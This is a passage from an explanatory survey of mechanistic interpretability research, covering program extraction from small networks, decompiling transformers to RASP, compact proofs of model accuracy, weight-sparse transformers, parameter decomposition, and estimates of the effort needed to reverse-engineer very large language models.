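The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. With modulus 5, the right answer scores 0.809 for the pair 3 and 4, but only 0.309 for 0 and 2, which have the same sum modulo 5. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs. When two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is so close to the centre that the line it lies on is hard to identify, so the network needs several circles. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

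Zhong and colleagues checked both formulas against this network's output scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained about 75% even though it describes the wrong mechanism.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by several others. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons with frequency 15 responds to roughly every fourth number, since 59/15 is about 3.9. Groups with other frequencies respond at other spacings, and the right answer is the number that fits all the groups. The abstract description may well be correct, but anyone editing the weights would still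 need to know which version a network uses.

### Automatic extraction

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry forward a vector of activations called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form, because training tends to produce weights that obscure the program they implement, as in the rescaled XOR network.

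The next step is to find out what the hidden state stores. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. Once each cluster has a pair of bits as its label, the network amounts to a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. For binary addition it found:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
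```

Here c and d are the current digits, b is the carry, a is the output digit and ^ means "exclusive or". This is the column addition taught in schools. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program works for all binary numbers, including those outside the test set.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks didn't learn perfectly, so in all 30 of MIPS's failures, the network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't extract a program from it. In some cases the hidden states were too noisy, which put a few wrong entries in the table. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network computed with continuous quantities instead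 of whole numbers.

Code extracted from a network is not always readable. One program for adding the last five numbers in a list contained lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". After MIPS simplified the weights, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Decompiling transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues designed a dialect, D-RASP, with these main operations:

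- "select" compares each position in the input with itself and the earlier ones, and scores each pair.
- "aggregate" averages a variable over those positions, using the scores as weights.
- "element_wise_op" applies a function at each position separately.
- "project" turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

Every program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position's number.

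The first stage rewrites the transformer as a D-RASP program without changing what it computes. At the start of a transformer, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention head compares two such sums, so its score expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Huang and colleagues multiply the weights in each term together to get a table. The token-with-token table has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is that pair's contribution to the attention score. The tables don't use the individual dimensions of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing. Later layers are handled the same way, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the attention heads.

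The rewriting is exact only if the network can work without its usual layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector by the spread of its values. Huang and colleagues replaced this step with a fixed linear operation, which usually made little difference in the networks that were later turned into programs.

An exact translation can still be too long to be useful to a reader. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network with four heads became 56 lines of D-RASP. A four-layer network with four heads per layer became 16,201,616 lines, because the number of routes through the network grows exponentially with the number of layers.

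The second stage simplifies the program. Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each part and train the gates to shut off as many parts as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. They work in steps so that they never have to write out all 16 million lines. They also split functions of several variables into functions of one variable where possible. Finally, they try to replace the remaining functions and tables with simple ones from a library, such as "pick the largest" or "same token". They count decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same predictions as the network at every position that counted in training. For both networks trained to find the most frequent character, the program shrank to three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common one.

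Huang and colleagues tried to decompile networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Whether a network could handle the longer inputs was a good predictor of whether they could decompile it.

| Type of task | Tasks where a network handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Tasks where none did | Of these, decompiled |
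|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One of the formal languages consists of correctly nested brackets, up to four deep. At each point the network has to give all the symbols that could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. With its variables renamed, the extracted program is:

```
1. shares   = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
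2. verdicts = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores   = project(inp=verdicts, op=(inp==out))
4. allowed  = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 has an empty selector, so it weights every position so far equally. The result is each symbol's share of those positions, including the start marker that begins every string. After "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets.

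Line 2 determines what is allowed. An opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker. A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the string may end if the two are equal. The rule uses the start marker because the network has averages rather than counts. The marker appears exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one, and four times its share to a depth of four. After "((((", the share of the start marker is 1/5, that of opening brackets is 4/5, and that of closing brackets is 0. The difference between the bracket shares is 4/5, which is not less than four times 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed.

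Line 3 passes each verdict to the matching symbol as a score, and line 4 converts the scores to values between 0 and 1. A symbol is allowed if its score is positive.

However, line 2 is not fully code, because it calls a function that the network learned. The rules above are Huang and colleagues' description of how that function behaves, illustrated on 11 sample inputs. The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is entirely code, because every operation came from the library. At each position, it records the previous token. To continue the copy, it finds the position where the recorded token matches the current one and outputs the token at that position. So when copying "d g k", after writing "d" it finds the "g" that followed "d" in the original and outputs it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models.

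Huang and colleagues argue that the failures on networks that can't handle longer inputs aren't the method's fault, because such networks probably rely on heuristics that no short program can express. This is plausible, but a failed extraction doesn't show that there was no program to extract. Decompilation worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed for 3 because replacing the layer normalisation changed the network's behaviour too much. A short program probably exists for depth 3 too, since the method found one for each of the other depths.

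Another approach is to design the network to be easy to read. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a "Discrete Transformer" that training pushes towards discrete choices. It performed comparably to MIPS on the discrete tasks they shared, and could also handle some tasks with continuous intermediate values. Weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to zero, apply a similar idea to language and code. But neither helps with a network already trained in the usual way.

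### Proving that an explanation is complete

A program that matches a network on 90% of sampled inputs could be wrong about the rest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test by using an explanation of how a network works to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, with about 8,000 weights each, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks got 99.92% right on average. Each network copies what it attends to, and the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1, so 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 62.

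To ablate the parts of a network that they can't explain, researchers normally set those parts to zero or to an average value. In a proof, they have to assume that those parts take the worst possible values, so anything they don't understand lowers the accuracy they can guarantee. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs would give a perfect guarantee without requiring any understanding, so the test of understanding is whether a much shorter proof can still give a good guarantee. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

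| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof checks far fewer cases because of a mathematical property of these networks. If a network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The third proof reduces the checking further by grouping all numbers well below the maximum and assuming the worst case within that group. It also relies on some parts of the network barely varying. Without one of the tricks that exploit this, the guarantee falls from 70% to 35%.

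Most of the difficulty comes from small errors. The explanation describes the table of attention scores very well, because one pattern in the table is about 620 times larger than the next. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was orders of magnitude smaller than this assumption implied. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is missing something, or only that the remaining noise has no pattern to explain. Still, among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be better for the networks that the explanation described more accurately.

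### What language lacks

These networks are small, their tasks have formal rules, and a short program can do each task. Language models differ in all of these respects, but size may be the least fundamental difference. Huang and colleagues could reduce 16 million lines to three because the network's behaviour could be written as a three-line program. If the behaviour had no short description, their program would still be very long.

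Some methods depend more than others on the task having formal rules. Gross and colleagues could prove a minimum accuracy because every input had one right answer. Ordinary text usually has many acceptable next words, so a proof about a language model would need some other precisely defined property, and some properties, such as honesty, have no formal definition. Decompilation doesn't need a right answer, because it compares the program with the network itself.

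The lack of a short program is harder to overcome. Language models learn grammar and many facts, and Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program. A fact such as the capital of Australia doesn't follow from a rule, so a complete program would have to include it, along with millions of others. Even a perfect decompilation would be mostly reference tables, which a reader could search but not understand as a whole.

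Some things language models do, such as copying, closing brackets and simple arithmetic, are much more like the tasks in this section. Induction heads in real language models suggest they may contain short programs for such tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test their method on language models, and the method would first have to isolate such a program from everything else the model computes.

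## How much of a language model has been reverse-engineered?

Nobody has reverse-engineered a whole language model. Researchers have traced a few simple behaviours in small models, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, down to individual weights. They have also split nearly all the weight matrices of one 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 simple parts, but have studied only a few of the ways those parts work together.

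Researchers have two main ways to reverse-engineer a language model. They can train a new model so that its weights stay readable, which gives cleaner explanations, but of a model that nobody would otherwise use. They can also split an ordinary model's weights into simpler pieces, but then it is harder to tell whether the model uses those pieces.

### Training a model to be readable

In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights set to zero. After each training step they kept the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. They began with nearly all weights nonzero and kept fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand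 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of dimensions, which discourages superposition.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model using an on/off switch on every node, similar to Huang and colleagues' gates. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which means it typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

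The circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss from dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, but its performance fell sharply when they froze only the circuit. The second test is more informative because the pruning had selected circuits that would pass the first.

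The smallest circuit that they describe in full has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. A string in these examples opens with the token `("` or `('`. The first block of neurons turns this token into two signals. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both tokens. The other is the quote type, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
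2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives. It uses the quote type as its value, which is the information it copies.
3. The last token in the prompt always sends out the same query, so it attends to the opening quote. The head copies the quote type to the last token, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value a single one.

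This circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because the other connections are so few, Gao and colleagues thought someone might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They were less hopeful about a circuit for closing brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections.

The bracket circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. But the average depends on length, so two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average, 0.1, as one in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the sparse model treat a flat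 list as nested by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. These predictions are good evidence for the explanation, since nobody had fitted it to such inputs. The network for nested brackets in the previous section avoided the problem by comparing the brackets' share with the start marker's share, which shrinks at the same rate.

Gao and colleagues traced three circuits by hand in this way. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

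Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Removing more weights makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A less drastic option is to make only the attention of an already trained model sparse, as in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

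To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one. "Bridges" between the two translate the activations of one model into those of the other, so that a computation started in either model can be finished in the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and passed the change across a bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to represent these properties in a way that corresponds to the sparse model's, but the experiments covered only two signals and a four-layer model.

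### Can a small circuit be misleading?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. But the pruning could produce a circuit for a task that made no sense. Drori invented a rule that a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes followed this rule with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. The model would hardly have learned the invented rule from the stories, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by removing some parts of the model and keeping others.

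Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also get the pronoun right by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it didn't rely on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting 77 circuits used the shortcut and almost always failed when both people had the same gender.

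Drori blames the pruning method and does not argue against sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Averages may give more faithful circuits, but when Drori used them, the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. The evidence for the quote and bracket circuits goes beyond a low task loss, because Gao and colleagues checked the role of each node by intervening on it. The 16-fold figure is less secure because it relies on automatic pruning for all the tasks.

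### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a sparse model by choosing a weight and finding out when it matters, without picking a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. From those places, a language model wrote 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that predicts whether the weight matters at a given token. One function returns "true" when the token is "import" or "from".

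To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss) / (increase in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

They then measured the recovery from keeping the weight only where the description does not apply, and called this the inverse. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the description applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the description does not apply cuts the increase to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition rules out the description "always", which would get a perfect score for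 every weight.

The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest because a description had to score reliably well across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
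| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any column but falls between the last two. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, in line with the column for one new sample. The sparse models did better on every measure, and their relative advantage grew as the tests got stricter.

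The percentages leave out the weights that are exactly zero, which make up about 98–99% of the two sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that these are trivially interpretable because they do nothing. Including them would push the total close to 100% without explaining any more of the model's behaviour. The test covered only the blocks of neurons, not attention. The percentages also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models tested stayed the same.

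A description that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight does then. Most of the functions use only the current token or its neighbours, which can be too little even for a simple weight. For one weight in the quote circuit, the best function of the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could also use up to eight previous tokens. Weights that respond to meaning, or to something much earlier in the text, would fail the test even if they have a simple explanation.

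### Using a readable model to test other tools

Sparse models can also help test interpretability tools, since their parts are easier to identify. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the activations sparse instead of the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer, but at each token only the eight most active in a layer have any effect. A language model described what each of 100 neurons responds to, then used the descriptions to guess which new passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing.

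They also found small circuits for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping only 11 neurons preserves 95% of that probability. Removing those 11 and keeping the others still leaves about a fifth of it, so the other neurons can partly make the same prediction. The circuits consist only of neurons and don't include the model's attention, which is standard.

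Because each layer's output is a sum of eight known directions, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether other tools recover them. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct number of directions and the correct number active at once. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of 1%. But when they matched each true direction with the closest one the transcoder had found, the average cosine similarity was 0.71, which is the cosine of a 45° angle. For the sparse autoencoder it was 0.47. As in the earlier tests on artificial activations, a tool could reconstruct the output well without finding the right directions.

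The same model gave a rough measure of superposition. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse block into a dense one that imitates it, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

### Splitting an ordinary model into parts

Parameter decomposition starts with a model that someone has already trained. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a small language model at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

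W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent. It measures how far the activation vector extends along the direction v and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such parts in the same way, by what they read, when they are active and what they write. The last term, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents don't account for. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

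A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which the model needs only a few parts on any one input. A second network, trained at the same time, gives each part a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means removing some or all of the part should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means the part has to stay.

For example, both units in the counting network from the first section receive x₁ + x₂, so the network's first matrix can be split into one part that sends the sum to h₁ and another that sends it to h₂. On the input (0, 1), h₂ is zero with or without the second part, so that part has an importance of 0. On (1, 1), removing it changes the answer from 0 to 2, so its importance is 1.

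Suppose we remove both parts on (1, 1). The answer is still 0 because their effects cancel, so we might wrongly conclude that the network needs neither. Removing only the part for h₁ would give −2, which shows that the network needs it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested that the pruned circuits had the same flaw, because pruning can select a set of nodes to remove whose effects cancel to give the right answer.

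With tens of thousands of parts, nobody can try every combination. Random combinations help, but they could easily miss the few that do damage. So the method also uses an adversary, which searches by gradient ascent for the combination that changes the output most. It can remove parts wholly or partly, but only as far as their importance values allow. Training then adjusts the parts and the importance values to withstand these attacks. The full loss has five terms, each with its own weighting:

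- the change in the model's output under the adversary's removals
- the change under random removals
- the total of the importance values, so that each token needs few parts
- an extra penalty on parts that the model needs often
- the size of the leftover Δ

The fourth term discourages combining two unrelated jobs in a single part. If every importance value is 0 or 1, a part that the model needs on n tokens has a penalty proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). For one part that does two jobs, each on 100 different tokens, this expression is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. For two parts with one job each, the total is 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, so splitting the part lowers the penalty. The third term is 200 in both cases, so it would not favour the split.

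The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the table that converts tokens to vectors and back. Bushnaq and colleagues did not split that table, but they split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these had any measurable effect, and on average 205 of those, about 2%, have an importance above zero at a given token.

The researchers ran the model with different sets of parts in place to test how well the parts could replace it. The last column compares each version with an earlier training checkpoint of the original model.

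| Parts in place | Loss | Share of training after which the original was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds roughly to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.94 to choosing among 19. The parts that the method classifies as necessary therefore reproduce most of what the model does, but lose the improvements from most of its training.

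The adversarial test went less well. The method measures the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are the same. The adversary's removals gave a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust to the 160-step attack. They also argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, because a strong enough adversary might break even a correct decomposition by adding up many small, meaningless effects. But it is unclear how robust a correct decomposition should be, so it is hard to say how serious this failure is.

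### What the parts do, and how they compare with transcoders

Many of the parts have recognisable roles, including in attention, which transcoders do not decompose. One part of the matrix that produces queries is active on forms of "to be", and one part of the matrix that produces keys is active on the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair makes tokens attend to those just before them. Researchers usually credit that behaviour to a single attention head, but this pair acts across several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed parts of the query matrix one at a time, only removing this pair's query part caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. They also used the parts to edit the model by hand.

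Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter decomposition with two kinds of transcoder by replacing all four blocks of neurons at once. For a given number of active parts, parameter decomposition damaged the model's predictions less, however they counted the parts. The comparison favoured their method because they had trained it to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had learned to reproduce each layer. The advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders still did worse when the test differed from their training objective. They also tested how easily a language model could spot the odd one out among passages that activate a part. The two approaches scored about the same if very small importance values were ignored.

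The methods differed more clearly when the researchers varied how many parts each could use. A transcoder with a larger dictionary tends to divide broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features it finds depends on the chosen dictionary size. With parameter decomposition, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 whether the researchers allowed half or four times the original number. The rule about combinations explains this, because if the method split one real part into many narrow copies, the adversary could switch them all on together and make the output far too large. The stable count doesn't prove that the parts are real, but a count that grew with the limit would have been a reason to doubt them.

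### Decomposing less of the model, or doing it more cheaply

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power, and much of the result may be irrelevant to a given question. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the parts that handle chosen inputs, and let one large catch-all part handle everything else. In a four-layer language model, they extracted the parts that process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the whole model. They also isolated memorised passages in a 12-layer model.

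Vigouroux and Sharkey tested their method on a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon in the first section. When only one feature was targeted, ordinary decomposition found parts that were accurate only for that feature's activations, along with many useless ones. Their method found one part in each matrix, and in the first and last matrices this part was similar to the one from a full decomposition. But in a version of the network with an extra matrix that passes both dimensions through unchanged, targeting one feature recovered only a portion of that matrix, while targeting three recovered all of it. A mechanism found from a narrow set of inputs may therefore be incomplete, and the result alone would not show what is missing.

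Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, combine ideas from both routes. They approximate a trained weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. By contrast, a rank-one part of a neuron matrix in Bushnaq and colleagues' model can have 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 connections. Yan and colleagues choose A and B to minimize the error on activations the model produces, which gives less weight to directions the model rarely uses. Another version uses only the weights.

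When sparse factors replaced a single matrix, they matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1% as much data, and their circuits usually needed fewer connections. The comparison with parameter decomposition used a modified version of that method, because the original did not reproduce single matrices well enough for a fair comparison of circuits. The largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters, but sparse factors replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices, and their nonzero values had to be retrained because the errors in separate matrices added up.

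Like Gao and colleagues, Yan and colleagues judge a circuit by keeping or removing it while the other units stay at their averages. This test does not settle some of Drori's concerns about faithfulness. But they choose units by ranking their estimated effects rather than by training the selection to lower the loss, so the pruning is less likely to create a behaviour the original model lacks. Fewer connections also make a circuit easier to trace, but someone still has to work out what it does.

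### How large a model, and how much of it?

Size alone says little about progress, because the larger the model, the less of it researchers have taken apart.

| Method | Largest model | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Three simple coding tasks, traced by hand |
| Parameter decomposition of nearly all weights | 67 million parameters | Case studies of three attention patterns, a pronoun and closing brackets |
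| Targeted decomposition | 12-layer transformer | Selected inputs, such as memorised passages |
| Sparse factors for all attention and neuron matrices | GPT-2 Small | Circuits for standard test tasks |
| Sparse factors for one matrix | Qwen3.5-27B | The matrix's part in test tasks |

Nobody has measured what share of a language model's behaviour these methods explain, and the answer would depend heavily on the measure. The necessary parts of the 67-million-parameter model give a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original and 10.83 for guessing at random among its 50,277 tokens. The parts therefore preserve 97% of the model's improvement over random guessing, but only 12% when measured by training compute. The second figure is more useful for judging an explanation of the whole model, because a model learns common patterns early and spends most of its training on rarer ones. Both figures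 measure how well the parts reproduce the model, and a person could use those parts to explain only a much smaller share of its behaviour.

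## Could reverse-engineering reach the largest models?

No current method can reverse-engineer a model with a trillion parameters, but nobody has shown that it's impossible. The number of parts is the most obvious obstacle, though it may be easier to overcome than some others.

### How long would it take to read the parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues found 9,972 working parts in their 67-million-parameter model. A trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times as large, so if the number of parts grows in proportion, it would have about 149 million. At one minute per part, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,240 years to read them all.

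The assumption that the number of parts grows in proportion rests on one small model. Even within that model, the number of working parts ranges from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first. The estimate also depends on what the number of parts is proportional to. Bushnaq and colleagues did not split the table that converts tokens to vectors, which holds more than half of the small model's parameters but would be a tiny share of a large model's. Leaving the table out of the parameter count raises the estimate. On the other hand, a part of a wide matrix contains more weights than a part of a narrow one, so the number of parts might grow only with the model's depth and width. A model with 200 layers and 20,000 numbers in each activation vector has about a trillion parameters.

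| The number of parts grows with | Parts in a trillion-parameter model | Working years at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 149 million | 1,240 |
| Parameters outside the token table | 356 million | 2,970 |
| Depth times width | 13 million | 108 |

Eric Ho of Goodfire guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. On the first assumption, 150 people spending a minute on each part could read every part in a little over eight years. But Gao and colleagues spent about a day tracing each of their circuits by hand, which works out at 40 minutes per node for the smallest circuit, which has 12 nodes. At that rate, the same 150 people would need about 330 years.

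They would also have to work out how the parts combine. The small model's 9,972 parts form about 50 million pairs, and one person spending a minute on each would need over 400 working years. Most of those pairs probably don't matter, but someone would still have to identify the ones that do.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to find the connections that matter in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder on its neurons, then calculated the direct effect of each token, position and feature on each feature and each possible next token. They did the same for the scores that control attention. The model doesn't store these "virtual weights" separately, because every connection passes through the same 256 dimensions. There are 331 million virtual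 weights, over 100 times the number of parameters.

Many virtual weights are accidents. When the model is given the chemical name "ACETYLCHOLINE", it correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight. It arises because the model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap, much as the three arrows at 120° gave false readings on one another. Someone who read the connections from "IN" in order of size would therefore start with one that does nothing useful.

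Turner and colleagues therefore measured how much each weight affects the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a weight w from the current token to a possible next token, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s·p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to that next token, and s is 1 where the current token is the one the weight starts from and 0 everywhere else. The average covers all the text, so a weight from a rare token tends to score low. Suppose two weights start from a token that makes up 1% of the text. A weight of 2 towards a next token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.00000002. A weight of 0.5 towards a next token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.00026, about 13,000 times as much. The "utions" weight is large but has little effect, because other parts of the model almost always outvote it.

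A second measure, helpfulness, is the increase in loss when researchers remove the weight. If a positive weight favours a token that is never the right answer, removing it changes the loss by log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)), which is always negative, so the "utions" weight can only increase the loss.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but among the rest, effectiveness did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones. From a sample of 7,765 weights, Turner and colleagues estimated that nearly half are helpful on average. Even if they counted only the statistically clear cases, a person would still have tens of millions of weights to read in this single-layer model.

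A reader willing to lose some detail would have fewer weights to examine. In the sample, about 2.4% of the weights (8 million) provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% (45 million) provide 99%. These figures sum the effects of removing weights one at a time, but the effect of removing many at once may differ from that sum. When Turner and colleagues used effectiveness to choose which 1% of the model's virtual weights to keep, its performance dropped severely.

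Some large weights are misleading because other inputs cancel their effect. One feature detects new lines in code, yet its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The model also sends position information to this feature through attention, and the two signals add up to a nearly constant value, so position has little effect on the feature.

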